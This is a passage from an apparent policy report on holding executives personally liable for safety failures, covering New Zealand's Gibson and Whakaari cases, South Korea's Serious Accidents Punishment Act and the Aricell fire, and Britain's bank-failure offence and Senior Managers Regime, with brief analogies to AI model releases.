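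More tellingly, courts had convicted the company in four earlier cases while Gibson was in charge. In two of them, stevedores fell after the port failed to make workers follow its safety rules. In another, its pilot boats broke speed limits on more than 3,400 journeys.

In the fourth case, a night-shift driver died in August 2018 when his straddle carrier, a tall vehicle for moving containers, tipped over. The port had previously run a project that successfully reduced the number of tipping alarms, so staff stopped monitoring them. By the time of the accident, there were as many alarms as before the project. Gibson accepted at his trial that all four cases involved failures of monitoring or supervision.

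### What a chief executive has to verify

Bonnar held that the head of a large company need not take part in its daily operations, but cannot simply leave safety to specialists or assume that the company is obeying the law because nobody has said otherwise. The head must know enough about the work to recognise its real hazards, make sure that the people responsible for safety are competent, and monitor how well they do the job. The head must also get reliable information, be prepared to question it, and have reviews or audits test whether staff follow the rules.

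The expert witnesses distinguished "work as done" from "work as imagined" by managers. The port did well in annual audits by the state accident insurer, but these mainly examined paperwork. Gibson's own expert conceded that Gibson could have learned from them only that the system looked solid "on paper". An AI company's safety policy could also diverge from its engineers' practice.

Gibson appealed to the High Court. In *Gibson v Maritime New Zealand*, Gault (2026) upheld the conviction but declined to endorse a general list of principles, preferring to apply the words of the Act. Bonnar's list is therefore a useful guide for executives but not a binding test.

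The appeal judgment is more specific about what Gibson should have done. He should have sought better measures of whether the exclusion rule worked, and taken steps to have someone monitor compliance at night. He should also have asked why Lander's scheme had made so little progress. The port relied on workers to keep their distance when it could have used physical barriers. Gibson had been interested in electronic exclusion zones since 2016, but apparently nobody considered simpler measures. Soon after Kalati's death, the port closed off whole bays with cones, and later with signs.

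### Why his good record did not save him

Gibson had improved safety at the port. He expanded the safety team, introduced a computerised system for reporting incidents and ran workshops to hear from staff. Seeing lashers remove locks from containers hanging above the wharf "scared the living daylights" out of him, so he had the port find a safer method, and it installed special platforms for the work. Elizabeth Coutts, who chaired the board, placed him in the top quarter of the many chief executives she had worked with. Even the prosecution's main safety expert agreed that he was conscientious and cared about his workers.

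Gault accepted almost all of this and thought the prosecution had understated it. He also recognised the huge extra burden that Covid had placed on Gibson. But acting reasonably in most respects does not excuse an unreasonable omission, so the court had to decide whether a reasonable chief executive would have done more about this particular danger.

Gibson also argued that he had relied on competent managers and expert advisers. The High Court agreed that officers may do this when reasonable, and that he could trust expert advice that the three-container rule was suitable. That did not mean anyone had advised him that lashers always followed the rule. Even if someone had, he would have needed to know that the advice had a proper basis.

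Courts in New South Wales and Queensland had acquitted two directors, Mr Doble and Mr Walshaw, in 2024 after they made a similar argument. Each had relied on a manager responsible for safety. According to the New Zealand prosecutors, Doble's company had received several official notices about the problem that later killed someone. The Australian court nevertheless found that Doble had no reason to distrust his compliance manager, and criticised the prosecutor for never specifying what Doble should have done. Gault thought that these cases depended on their particular facts. They did, but how well the prosecutors prepared probably also contributed to the different results.

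Maritime New Zealand also left gaps in its case against Gibson. It called nobody who reported directly to him, did not obtain the records in the incident system, and offered no evidence of what the heads of other New Zealand ports were doing. It relied heavily on an Australian safety consultant who had reviewed documents. Bonnar had said that common practice could help a court but was not decisive, because a whole industry may be careless. Gault thought Bonnar had discounted evidence of common practice too readily, but was satisfied that the consultant was qualified to say what a reasonable officer would have done.

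This was the defence's best point, because a court should be slow to convict someone of falling below the standard of a reasonable chief executive without hearing what other chief executives did. The conviction still seems right. The danger of standing near a suspended load is long known and obvious, and Gibson knew that a night-shift driver had died after the port stopped monitoring a known risk, so it would have been natural for him to ask who was watching the lashers at night. Some of the other criticisms, such as the lack of an annual safety plan, had much less to do with Kalati's death, and Gault put that one aside.

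Gibson's lawyer complained that the trial judge had held Gibson's hands-on style against him. Gault agreed that judging an involved chief executive more harshly than a remote one with the same responsibilities would defeat the purpose of the Act, but he did not think the trial judge had done this.

### The verdict and the fine

Bonnar found the charge proved on exclusion zones and verification, but not on coordination. The coordination allegation was about a change the port made during the pandemic, when it put workers into small groups and removed the supervisor who had kept track of lashers by radio. There was no evidence that other businesses managed such changes much more formally, and the judge could not be sure that Gibson had failed in his duty.

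In February 2025 Bonnar fined Gibson NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 towards the cost of the prosecution. On 31 March 2026 the High Court dismissed his appeals against conviction and sentence. Gault considered him slightly less culpable than Bonnar had. Gibson had not known about the unsafe practices or been wilfully blind to them, but his failure had continued for 15 months and concerned a risk that the port had classed as critical.

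### The owners of Whakaari

The volcano on Whakaari/White Island erupted in December 2019 while tourists were visiting, killing 22 people. Three brothers, Andrew, James and Peter Buttle, were directors of Whakaari Management, the company that licensed the tours. WorkSafe, New Zealand's main workplace safety regulator, charged the company and each brother. In September 2023 the trial judge dismissed the charges against the brothers because there was too little evidence of what each of them had done or failed to do. The company's failings were not enough to prove that each director had failed, since one might have pressed for better precautions and been outvoted. Gibson's prosecutors had an easier task, because he held a post with defined safety responsibilities and there was a record of reports and decisions from his time in it.

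The judge convicted Whakaari Management, but the High Court overturned the conviction. Courts of New Zealand's *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2025) explains that, as a matter of law, the company did not manage or control the workplace where the tours took place. The same reasoning would have undermined the case against the directors, because if the company had no duty, they could not have failed to ensure that it complied.

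### Objections from the boardroom, and a bill

Earlier prosecutions of officers in New Zealand tended to involve small companies whose owners were closely involved in the work, according to Scoop's *Port Of Auckland CEO Conviction Sets New Health And Safety Precedent*. Gibson's case showed that the duty could also be enforced in a company with about 650 employees and several layers of management.

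Gibson's lawyers objected, as many directors would, that the prosecution had made him a proxy for the company and had singled him out although the board had ultimate oversight of safety. Gault replied that the board's responsibility did not cancel the chief executive's. That is a fair defence of charging Gibson, but it does not explain why he was the only officer charged.

After the appeal, the law firm Simpson Grierson told directors in a client note, *High Court upholds Gibson conviction*, that their safety duties are personal and that they cannot delegate them. Directors can still delegate the work, provided they have good reason to believe that somebody is doing it.

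NBR's *Gibson conviction confirms who’s responsible for health & safety* reports that the Health and Safety at Work Amendment Bill would change the distinction between a director's due diligence duty and management. Gault had found no clear line between the two in the existing Act. A clearer line would probably help non-executive directors, who meet a few times a year, more than a chief executive like Gibson, whose job was largely to manage.

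## South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act

Tony Gibson was fined for failing to check that his port's safety rules worked. In South Korea, a chief executive who neglects a similar duty can go to prison if somebody dies. The Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect on 27 January 2022 for companies with at least 50 employees and two years later for smaller ones, though its workplace rules do not apply to businesses with fewer than five.

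Parliament wanted the Act to cover people whom the older safety law usually missed. That law punishes the person who committed the breach and the company. Kim (2024) explains that companies mostly delegate safety work to a safety executive, site manager or factory head, so the chief executive often escaped punishment.

### A duty to build a safety system

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text of the Act, *SERIOUS ACCIDENTS PUNISHMENT ACT* (2021), places its duties on the "responsible managing officer", who is either the person who represents the business and has general authority over it, or someone who takes charge of safety "in a corresponding manner". Much of the litigation has been about the second half of that definition, because it seems to let a company make someone other than its chief executive responsible.

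The responsible officer must provide the staff and budget needed to prevent accidents, make plans to prevent repeat accidents, carry out government orders to fix problems, and ensure that the company can comply with other safety laws. A presidential decree specifies nine measures for the first duty. They include a procedure suited to the business for finding and removing hazards, a budget for acting on the findings, regular evaluation of safety managers, and a manual for responding to a serious accident. The officer must check several of these measures every six months. The duties also protect contractors' workers if the company actually controls the place or equipment.

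A separate chapter of the Act applies the same penalties when a defect in a product's design, manufacture or management kills a member of the public. The Act defines a product as manufactured or processed movable property, which would cover a factory robot much more easily than an AI model running on a remote server.

### Linking the chief executive to a death

The prosecutor must prove that the officer failed to take a required measure and that this failure resulted in the death. Courts usually look for two links. Suppose a chief executive never sets up a procedure for reporting broken machine guards, so a supervisor leaves a guard broken and a worker is killed. The missing procedure led to the supervisor's breach, and the breach led to the death. But if the guard had broken only a minute before the accident, a reporting procedure would not have helped, and the chief executive would have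 a good defence.

Korean criminal law punishes only intentional conduct unless a statute provides otherwise. To be convicted, the officer must therefore have deliberately failed to perform the duty, or at least accepted that it might not be performed, but need not have expected anyone to die. In principle, the prosecutor must prove more than under New Zealand's duty, which an officer can breach through carelessness alone.

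If someone dies, the penalty is at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won, about US$750,000. The company can be fined up to 5 billion won. The one-year minimum does not guarantee time in prison, because the judge can choose a fine instead and can suspend any prison term of three years or less. A defendant with a suspended sentence normally stays out of prison unless he commits another crime. The Act sets no maximum term for a fatal accident, so the general limit of 30 years applies.

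### The first convictions

The first verdict under the Act came in April 2023. A subcontractor's worker had fallen from the fifth floor of a nursing hospital during construction of an extension, at a site without safety railings or harnesses. The Asia Business Daily's *Even with Family Agreement, 'If Like This' Imprisonment Possible* reports that the main contractor's chief executive received a prison sentence of 18 months, suspended for three years.

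Later that month, another court sent a chief executive to prison for the first time under the Act. According to the law firm Daeryun, he ran a steel company where a subcontractor's maintenance worker died in an accident with a heat shield. The Supreme Court upheld his one-year sentence. Another worker had died at the company in 2021, which probably explains why the executive's sentence was harsher than the hospital contractor's.

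Prosecutors brought their first charges under the Act in a case where nobody died. Sixteen workers at an electronics manufacturer developed toxic hepatitis after inhaling a solvent. The Act also covers groups of injuries and illnesses, for which the maximum sentence is seven years in prison. HRD's *Negligence of Responsible Management Party led to industrial accident* records that in November 2023 the company's head received a one-year prison sentence, suspended for three years.

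### The Aricell fire

On 24 June 2024, lithium batteries exploded at Aricell's factory in Hwaseong, south of Seoul. The fire killed 23 workers, 18 of them foreigners, and injured nine people.

Aricell had warnings before the fire, according to the prosecutors' account reported in 최 (2026), *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*. Its batteries had exploded three times between November 2021 and March 2022, but the company had not treated this as a hazard to plan for, and it carried out no risk assessment in 2023. Another battery exploded two days before the fire. Prosecutors said Aricell should then have stopped work on batteries made at the same time, tested them and stored them separately. Instead, it piled them up in large quantities in the workshop where the fire later broke out, which had no heat or gas detectors.

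Aricell's chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, denied being the responsible officer. His son, Park Joong-un, was a senior executive who oversaw operations. The courts found that nobody at the company had enough authority to count as its safety chief, so the duties belonged to the father.

Prosecutors accused Park of failing to create the procedures, budget and emergency manual that a lithium battery factory needed. The charge did not depend on whether he had heard about the explosion two days earlier. This makes the Act useful against executives who avoid bad news, because they can't easily deny knowing that they never set up a safety system.

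In September 2025, a district court sentenced the father and son to 15 years each, which Xinhua's *S. Korean top court finalizes 4-year sentence for battery maker CEO* (2026) describes as the heaviest sentence since the Act took effect. The judges found that Park's failures had led the managers on site to neglect their own duties, and that this neglect had led to the deaths.

In April 2026 an appeal court cut the father's sentence to four years and the son's to seven. It agreed that Park was the responsible officer and that he had failed to provide a suitable hazard procedure, a safety budget and an emergency manual, but it did not accept that he had failed to set safety goals. He had also failed to set standards for evaluating the factory's safety manager, but the court found no proof that this had contributed to the fire.

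The court also rejected charges about emergency exits and passageways. Jung (2026) reports in *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* that 21 of the victims were found in a second-floor work area, where partitions and a temporary wall stood between them and the exit. The judges held that the regulations required an exit for each building, not for each floor, and that no clear rule defined an emergency passageway. They also gave the defendants credit for compensation settlements with the families.

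Shin Ha-na, who led a legal support team for the victims, attacked the appeal ruling in 신 (2026), *위반은 했으나 처벌은 없다?*, arguing that the court had in effect told companies they could do without safety measures. Her anger is understandable, though a criminal court has good reason not to stretch an unclear regulation. Giving defendants credit for settlements is harder to defend. Compensation helps the families, but it doesn't make the original failure less serious, and a rich defendant can afford more of it.

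On 20 October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the sentences and an 800 million won fine for Aricell. The company had argued that it had rules and a plan for assessing risks. The court held that these did not satisfy the Act because they did not specifically address the danger of lithium fires and explosions.

### Can a safety chief take the blame?

Before the Act took effect, the government said that appointing a safety representative would not exempt the person with final authority over the business, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presentation of 9 Mandatory Requirements... Allocation of Personnel and Budget*. The courts seemed to agree for several years. *중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026) examined all 53 lower-court judgments up to July 2025 and found none that treated a chief safety officer as the responsible officer in his own right.

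That December, a court in Yeoju acquitted the chief executive of a main contractor after a subcontractor's worker on a raised platform was killed at a warehouse construction site. Prosecutors said that the chief executive should have evaluated the site's safety manager at least every six months, but the court found that the duties belonged to the company's chief safety officer. The law firm Shin & Kim calls this the first ruling to acquit a chief executive by treating the chief safety officer as the responsible manager, in *중대재해처벌법 위반사건에서 대표이사가 아닌 안전보건최고책임자(CSO)를 경영책임자로 보아 대표이사에게 무죄를 선고한 첫 판결* (2026).

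A case under the Act can also fail because prosecutors charge someone too senior. When a pile of stone dust collapsed at a quarry in Yangju and killed three workers, prosecutors charged the chairman of the corporate group under the Act. He received regular reports about the group's companies and sometimes gave instructions. Shin & Kim's note on the ruling explains that the responsible officer is ordinarily the company's own chief executive. Someone else qualifies only if he runs the business so closely that the chief executive cannot, or can hardly, perform the duties. The chairman did not meet this test, and prosecutors had charged the quarry company's chief executive only under other laws, so their case under the Act failed.

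In the Aricell appeal, the Supreme Court settled the test for who counts as the responsible officer. A safety chief can qualify if the chief executive has really handed over authority for safety and the safety chief has the final say within an allotted staff and budget. Courts must look at who gave instructions and approved decisions, not just at job titles. Even then, the chief executive remains responsible for matters that the safety chief cannot decide alone.

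This is a sensible compromise. A safety chief who can spend a budget at her own discretion should answer for how she spends it, but whoever set the budget should answer for it being too small. The test still leaves companies some room to avoid liability through how they structure themselves, and prosecutors will need internal records to show whether the safety chief really had that authority.

More junior staff can still be convicted when the head of the company is acquitted. In November 2026, 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 '중처법' 무죄* (2026) reported the acquittal of the head of an air cargo company in Incheon, where a mechanic was crushed to death while repairing a towing tractor. The company's safety manager and a team leader received suspended sentences for negligence and for violating the older safety law.

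### What sentences managers receive

Investigations are slow. By the end of March 2023, there had been 290 serious accidents, and officials had referred 51 cases to prosecutors. The National Assembly Research Service, which advises South Korea's parliament, counted 1,252 cases by July 2025, of which 917 were still under investigation.

By June 2026, trial courts had given judgment on 228 defendants, including companies, according to court administration figures reported by 장 (2026) in *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*. They acquitted 16, fined 75 and imposed prison terms on 107. They suspended 98 of those terms, so nine people went to prison. Eleven of the 16 district courts that had decided cases under the Act had sent no one to prison.

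Appeal courts dismissed 35 of the 49 appeals they decided, and the Supreme Court dismissed all six that reached it in that period. The labour ministry separately counted 85 managers whose sentences had become final by June 2026. Three had gone to prison and 77 had received suspended terms. Their companies' fines averaged 98 million won, about 2% of the maximum.

These totals don't separate large companies from small ones, but a large company's chief executive has little reason to expect prison. *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란* (김, 2026) reports on the steelmaker SeAH Besteel, where five workers had died at one factory since the Act took effect. In November 2026 its former chief executive received a two-year prison sentence, suspended for three years, as did the former head of the factory. The former head of SPL, a bakery company where a young worker died in 2022, also kept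 his suspended sentence on appeal.

Sentences may get longer. In September 2026 the Supreme Court's sentencing commission considered draft guidelines with a normal range of 18 months to four years for a fatal accident, and up to 15 years in aggravated cases. It had not set a date to adopt them. Judges can suspend terms of up to three years, so a manager could still avoid prison with a sentence in most of the normal range.

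### Did fewer workers die?

The Act's staggered start provides a rough comparison group. It applied to larger workplaces from 2022, and to workplaces with fewer than 50 employees and construction projects worth less than 5 billion won from 2024. The labour ministry counts deaths in accidents that it investigates for possible safety breaches.

| Deaths | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
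| Larger workplaces, covered from 2022 | 248 | 256 | 244 | 250 |
| Smaller workplaces, mostly covered from 2024 | 435 | 388 | 354 | 339 |
| Total | 683 | 644 | 598 | 589 |

Total deaths fell by 12% between 2021 and 2023, mostly in smaller workplaces, which the Act did not yet cover. Deaths there fell by 19%, compared with less than 2% in the larger workplaces that the Act covered. When the Act began covering small firms in 2024, their deaths fell by another 4%, more slowly than before.

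If deaths in larger workplaces had fallen as fast as those in smaller ones, there would have been about 202 in 2023 instead of 244. The two groups were probably changing for reasons other than the Act, because it is hard to believe that the Act made larger workplaces more dangerous. The figures are numbers of deaths, not rates per worker, so a slump in small building projects would lower the count for smaller workplaces without making any site safer. Rising construction costs also move some projects over the 5 billion won threshold into the larger group. Small firms may have started preparing before 2024, and a single disaster like Aricell can distort a year's total.

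The law may therefore have had a modest benefit, but the figures show no sign of a large one. 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reports that a broader official count, based on compensation claims, has also stayed above 800 deaths a year, and that companies' safety budgets have been growing faster than their research budgets. Executives seem to have responded to the threat of prosecution, although companies may be spending some of that money on better records instead of safer machines.

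The research institute of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, 민주노동연구원 (2025), asked safety staff on both the management and union sides how safety systems had changed in their companies. This is a reasonable way to find out whether companies are doing what the Act requires. It cannot establish whether the Act reduced deaths, because respondents cannot know what would have happened without it.

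### Vague duties and more paperwork

Employers complained from the start that the penalties were much harsher than in other countries. They also object that the duties are vague. The Act requires "necessary" staff and budget, and a manager may learn how much was necessary only after someone has died. The Asia Business Daily's *Full Enforcement on the 27th for Workplaces with Fewer Than 50 Employees* describes owners of small firms who feared prison but could not afford a safety manager and found few qualified people to hire.

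The unions' institute sees the Act's flexibility as deliberate. The Act borrows Britain's idea that managers should design a safety system to fit their own workplace, because no regulator could write detailed rules for every factory. The union confederation 민주노총 argued in *중대재해처벌법 50인(억) 미만 적용유예 연장의 문제점* (2023) that 80% of serious accidents happened in the small workplaces that employers wanted to exempt for longer.

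The unions have the better argument about small firms, since a worker needs a guard on a machine however few colleagues he has. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, but the Aricell ruling weakens it, because a battery manufacturer can tell without detailed regulations that its hazard procedure should cover battery explosions. There is a real danger that companies will produce paperwork without changing anything on the factory floor, but the courts seem alert to this. In Daeryun's reading of the acquittals, managers succeeded when they could show that people had carried out the documented measures.

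Some defendants argue the Act is unconstitutional. *중대재해처벌법의 위헌 여부 검토* (이, 2023) groups the objections under three principles: punishment should match personal fault, the law should treat people equally, and criminal statutes should be clear. The court in the solvent case refused to refer the question to the Constitutional Court, but a Busan court did so in March 2025, in a case against the head of a construction company. Park also sought a constitutional review while his Aricell appeal was pending, according to *'11년 감형' 아리셀 박순관, 중처법 위헌 신청까지…유족 "대법 판단, 지켜볼 것"* (최, 2026). The objection about fault seems the weakest of the three in his case, because the courts convicted him for what he himself had failed to set up.

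### Fining the company's profits

The government has since turned towards financial penalties. In September 2025 it proposed fining companies up to 5% of their operating profit if three or more workers died in a year because of safety breaches. Parliament passed the proposal on 1 October 2026 by 161 votes to 52 as an amendment to the older safety law.

*'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 본회의 통과⋯반복 산재엔 '등록 말소'* (김, 2026) describes the other changes. If a company has had its business suspended twice in three years and qualifies for a third suspension, the labour minister can ask the relevant authorities to cancel its registration. Workers gain wider rights to stop dangerous work, and people who report safety violations can receive rewards. The opposition People Power Party argued that bankrupting companies would destroy jobs without saving lives. A member of the governing party replied that very few companies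 have three such deaths in a year, and that each fine would reflect how serious the breaches were and what the company had done to prevent more.

For a large and profitable manufacturer, a penalty of 5% of operating profit could be many times the 98 million won that companies have typically paid under the 2022 Act. Regulators can impose it without a criminal trial, so they don't have to prove what the chief executive did or failed to do. But shareholders will bear most of the cost. The rewards for reporting violations may do more to help prosecutors build cases against executives, since an employee who reports a violation before an accident can leave a record of what management knew.

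## Britain's offence of causing a bank to fail

Section 36 of Britain's *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* concerns a single decision, whereas the executives in the earlier cases mostly went wrong in how they ran a business over months or years. A senior manager who takes a decision knowing it might cause his bank to fail can receive up to seven years in prison, an unlimited fine or both, if his conduct was bad enough and the bank does fail. The section also covers building societies and some large investment firms.

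This makes it a close model for a crime of releasing dangerous AI. A frontier AI developer also makes an identifiable decision on a particular date, usually after its staff have described the risks in writing.

### Why Parliament passed it

In 2008 the British government spent tens of billions of pounds rescuing banks, including Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). Prosecutors never charged the chief executives who had run the rescued banks into trouble. Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards, which reported in 2013. The Commission thought senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", and that no one is accountable unless a specific individual is. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, quotes these findings in *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*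 (2020).

The Commission proposed a system of personal responsibilities for senior bankers, enforced by regulators, and a crime of reckless misconduct in managing a bank. Parliament adopted both, but limited the crime to cases where a bank fails.

### What the prosecutor has to prove

RBS led a group that bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007, and a year later RBS needed rescuing. Section 36 does not apply to decisions taken before it came into force, but the decision to buy ABN AMRO shows how hard each element of the offence would be to prove.

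The defendant must have taken the decision, agreed to it, or failed to take steps he could have taken to prevent it. A finance director who thinks an acquisition is reckless but says nothing at the meeting can therefore be as guilty as the chief executive who proposed it. *Prosecuting bankers under the banking reform act 2013*, by barristers at 2 Hare Court, described the offence as including a failure to monitor reckless decisions. The offence's wording is narrower, because the defendant must also have been aware of the risk when the decision was taken. A manager who was not paying attention would usually escape liability. A manager whose bank weakened gradually through thousands of loans might also escape it, unless the prosecutor could trace the loans to a policy he had approved.

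The banker must have been aware of a risk that the decision could cause the bank to fail, not just that it could lose a lot of money. The Act sets no minimum size for that risk, and a banker could hardly deny that a huge acquisition carries some danger, but he can say he thought it negligible. He is also better off if he never asked about the risk, like the optometrist in *R v Rose*. The offence therefore does little about the Commission's first complaint, that bankers claimed ignorance.

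His conduct must also fall "far below what could reasonably be expected of a person in" his position, a test much like the one for dangerous driving. The financial regulator's 2011 report on RBS found that the information RBS had received from ABN AMRO amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". Having looked at so little would help to show that the directors were careless, but would make it harder to show that they were aware of the danger. The directors could also argue that the whole board had agreed, that shareholders had approved the deal overwhelmingly, and that Barclays had wanted to buy the same bank. A jury may hesitate to find that a banker fell far below a standard that his competitors were not meeting either, although the judge in Tony Gibson's case pointed out that an entire industry can be careless.

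Finally, the decision must have caused the failure. The Treasury's notes on the Act call causation an essential element, so proving that the decision was terrible would not be enough to convict. The 2011 report gave six main reasons for the collapse of RBS, including the acquisition, thin capital, heavy short-term borrowing and the general crisis. When a failure has several causes, a defendant could argue that his bank would have failed anyway.

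Under section 36, a bank fails if it becomes insolvent, if the authorities use certain statutory rescue powers, or if the deposit compensation scheme treats it as unable to pay claims. The government rescued RBS by buying its shares. A similar rescue today might not count as a failure, in which case the offence would not cover the kind of collapse that led Parliament to create it.

### Ten years without a known prosecution

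The offence came into force on 7 March 2016, according to *The Reckless Senior Banker* by the barrister Doyle. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with it since.

Prosecutors have had few opportunities to use the offence. In March 2023 the Bank of England used its rescue powers to sell the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC for £1, which probably counts as a failure under the Act. But the panic began with the American parent company, and section 36 applies only to senior managers of British institutions.

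Lawyers doubted the offence from the start. On the day it took effect, an opinion article in City AM, *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016), called it "an unworkable paper tiger". That seems fair as a prediction about prosecutions, because each element is difficult to prove and the prosecutor has to prove all of them about the same decision.

Some elements would be easier to prove against an AI executive whose company, like Anthropic, names the people who approve releases and gives them written risk reports. The final element, the firm's failure, would need replacing because an AI company can cause a disaster and remain profitable. A legislature could substitute deaths or serious damage, but the prosecutor would then have to trace the harm to the release, perhaps through a customer who misused the model or a hacker who stole it.

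### Named responsibilities and reasonable steps

Regulators rely much more on the Senior Managers Regime, which began on the same day as the offence. It covered banks first, then insurers from 2018 and most other financial firms from 2019. The PRA runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

A firm must get a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, such as chief executive, head of technology or chair of the risk committee. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. The firm must also assign certain duties, such as oversight of outsourcing, to a named person. These rules are meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

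Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and obeys the rules. They can delegate work, but must take reasonable steps to choose and supervise the people who do it. This duty is close to New Zealand's due diligence duty, except that breaching the British one is not a crime. Regulators can fine senior managers or ban them from the industry without a jury or proof beyond reasonable doubt.

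The 2013 Act would have required a senior manager to prove that he had taken reasonable steps whenever his part of the bank broke the rules. Parliament dropped this reverse burden in 2016, before it took effect, so the regulator now has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

A larger group of staff below the senior managers do work that could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm, not the regulators, must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs.

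### TSB's computer migration

In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, over a technology launch that went badly wrong. TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, had separated from Lloyds in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computers. Its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move it to a system that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run.

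Abarca was responsible for the migration and for supervising SABIS, whose Spanish company he had led until he joined TSB. The bank's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt its services.

TSB planned to switch systems in November 2017 but was not ready, and Abarca was instrumental in postponing the date. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the bank publicly announced a new target of early 2018 almost a month before its board approved a new plan. The work soon fell behind schedule. The plan included 15 principles for reducing risk, and in January 2018 TSB's risk staff warned that switching in April would mean departing from three of them. Meanwhile, services that had already moved to the new system, including the mobile app and cash machines, kept having problems. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job.

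On 5 April, about two weeks before the switch, SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying the system was ready. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS wrote that "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern". It had also asked its four most important suppliers to confirm they were prepared. Three had done so, and the fourth replied on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its backup option. All but one of the confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

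On 17 April, SABIS finished the tests mentioned in its letter. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. That day he signed a statement for the board saying that SABIS was prepared and that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon". The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending that the bank go ahead, but its papers did not include the letter.

TSB switched systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data moved successfully, but many customers could not use their accounts online, by phone or in branches. The problems affected 1.9 million people, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December. It could not realistically return to the old system.

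The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. He knew that tests were outstanding, but relied too heavily on a letter that was partly a statement of good intentions. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. It set the fine at £116,600, or 15% of his annual income of about £777,000. Because he settled, it reduced the fine to £81,620, a little over five weeks' pay. The PRA had already fined the bank £18.9 million.

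The criticism of Abarca is convincing, because asking for an updated letter would have taken him almost no effort. In his favour, he had helped to delay the switch once, outside consultants had produced more than 40 reports on the project, and the board had the final say. Regulators do not appear to have fined any other TSB executive over the migration.

Section 36 could not have applied, because TSB survived. Even if the bank had collapsed, the PRA's findings would not have been enough for a conviction, because they showed that Abarca knew the tests were incomplete, not that he knew the bank might fail. An AI executive who approved a release relying on an outside evaluator's unfinished tests would be in a similar position. If the company published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, the release would be just as hard to reverse.

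### Did managers behave differently?

The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers in early 2020, and 120 replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour, and 83% said it had improved how they and their immediate colleagues worked. Half the firms also thought it had made the industry more averse to risk. In an internal survey, about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

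In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objected that the survey covered less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 institutions the PRA regulates. A sample of that size can be good if the PRA chose it well. The bigger problem is that firms were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules, and the PRA advised caution for this reason.

Independent evidence came from the Banking Standards Board, an industry body that surveyed its member firms' employees every year. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This evidence is more persuasive because employees were judging their bosses rather than themselves. But the survey had no comparison group of firms outside the regime, and the population surveyed changed as the survey expanded.

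Records of what firms did are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut someone's bonus, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. Over about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined senior managers for breaking conduct rules, although there were about 7,850 senior roles.

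The FCA had 47 investigations into senior managers under way in April 2022, according to *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes. The senior managers regime probably made responsibilities clearer and executives more careful, but the evidence does not show that it prevented many failures.

### Loosening the regime

In July 2025 the government and the regulators began consulting on a simpler regime, aiming to halve the burden on firms. Most of the regulators' first changes, such as those to criminal record checks and temporary appointments, took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026).

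Larger changes need legislation. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), HM Treasury said it would remove the annual certification of less senior staff from statute and let regulators write their own rules instead. Firms could fill some senior roles by notifying the regulator, without waiting for its approval, but these appointees would have the same duties as other senior managers. The Treasury did not propose changing section 36. UK Parliament's page on the *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows the bill had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November 2026.

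On 22 October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimated that this could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that unsuitable people could get senior jobs if firms only had to notify the regulator of appointments rather than seek its approval. By late 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, but firms had withdrawn 98 applications in a year, and some of those candidates might well have been refused. Several firms, however, told the Treasury that the threat of personal accountability deterred foreign candidates, particularly Americans. A country that introduced similar rules for AI companies could expect the same complaint.

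Most of these changes would reduce paperwork without altering the duty to take reasonable steps. The riskiest is probably the plan to repeal the statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, because regulators might replace them with weaker ones. The PRA's case against Abarca relied on documents showing that supervising SABIS was his job. He shared responsibility for outsourcing with another senior manager, so without a written division of that responsibility, each could have blamed the other.

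## Technology executives investigated or prosecuted

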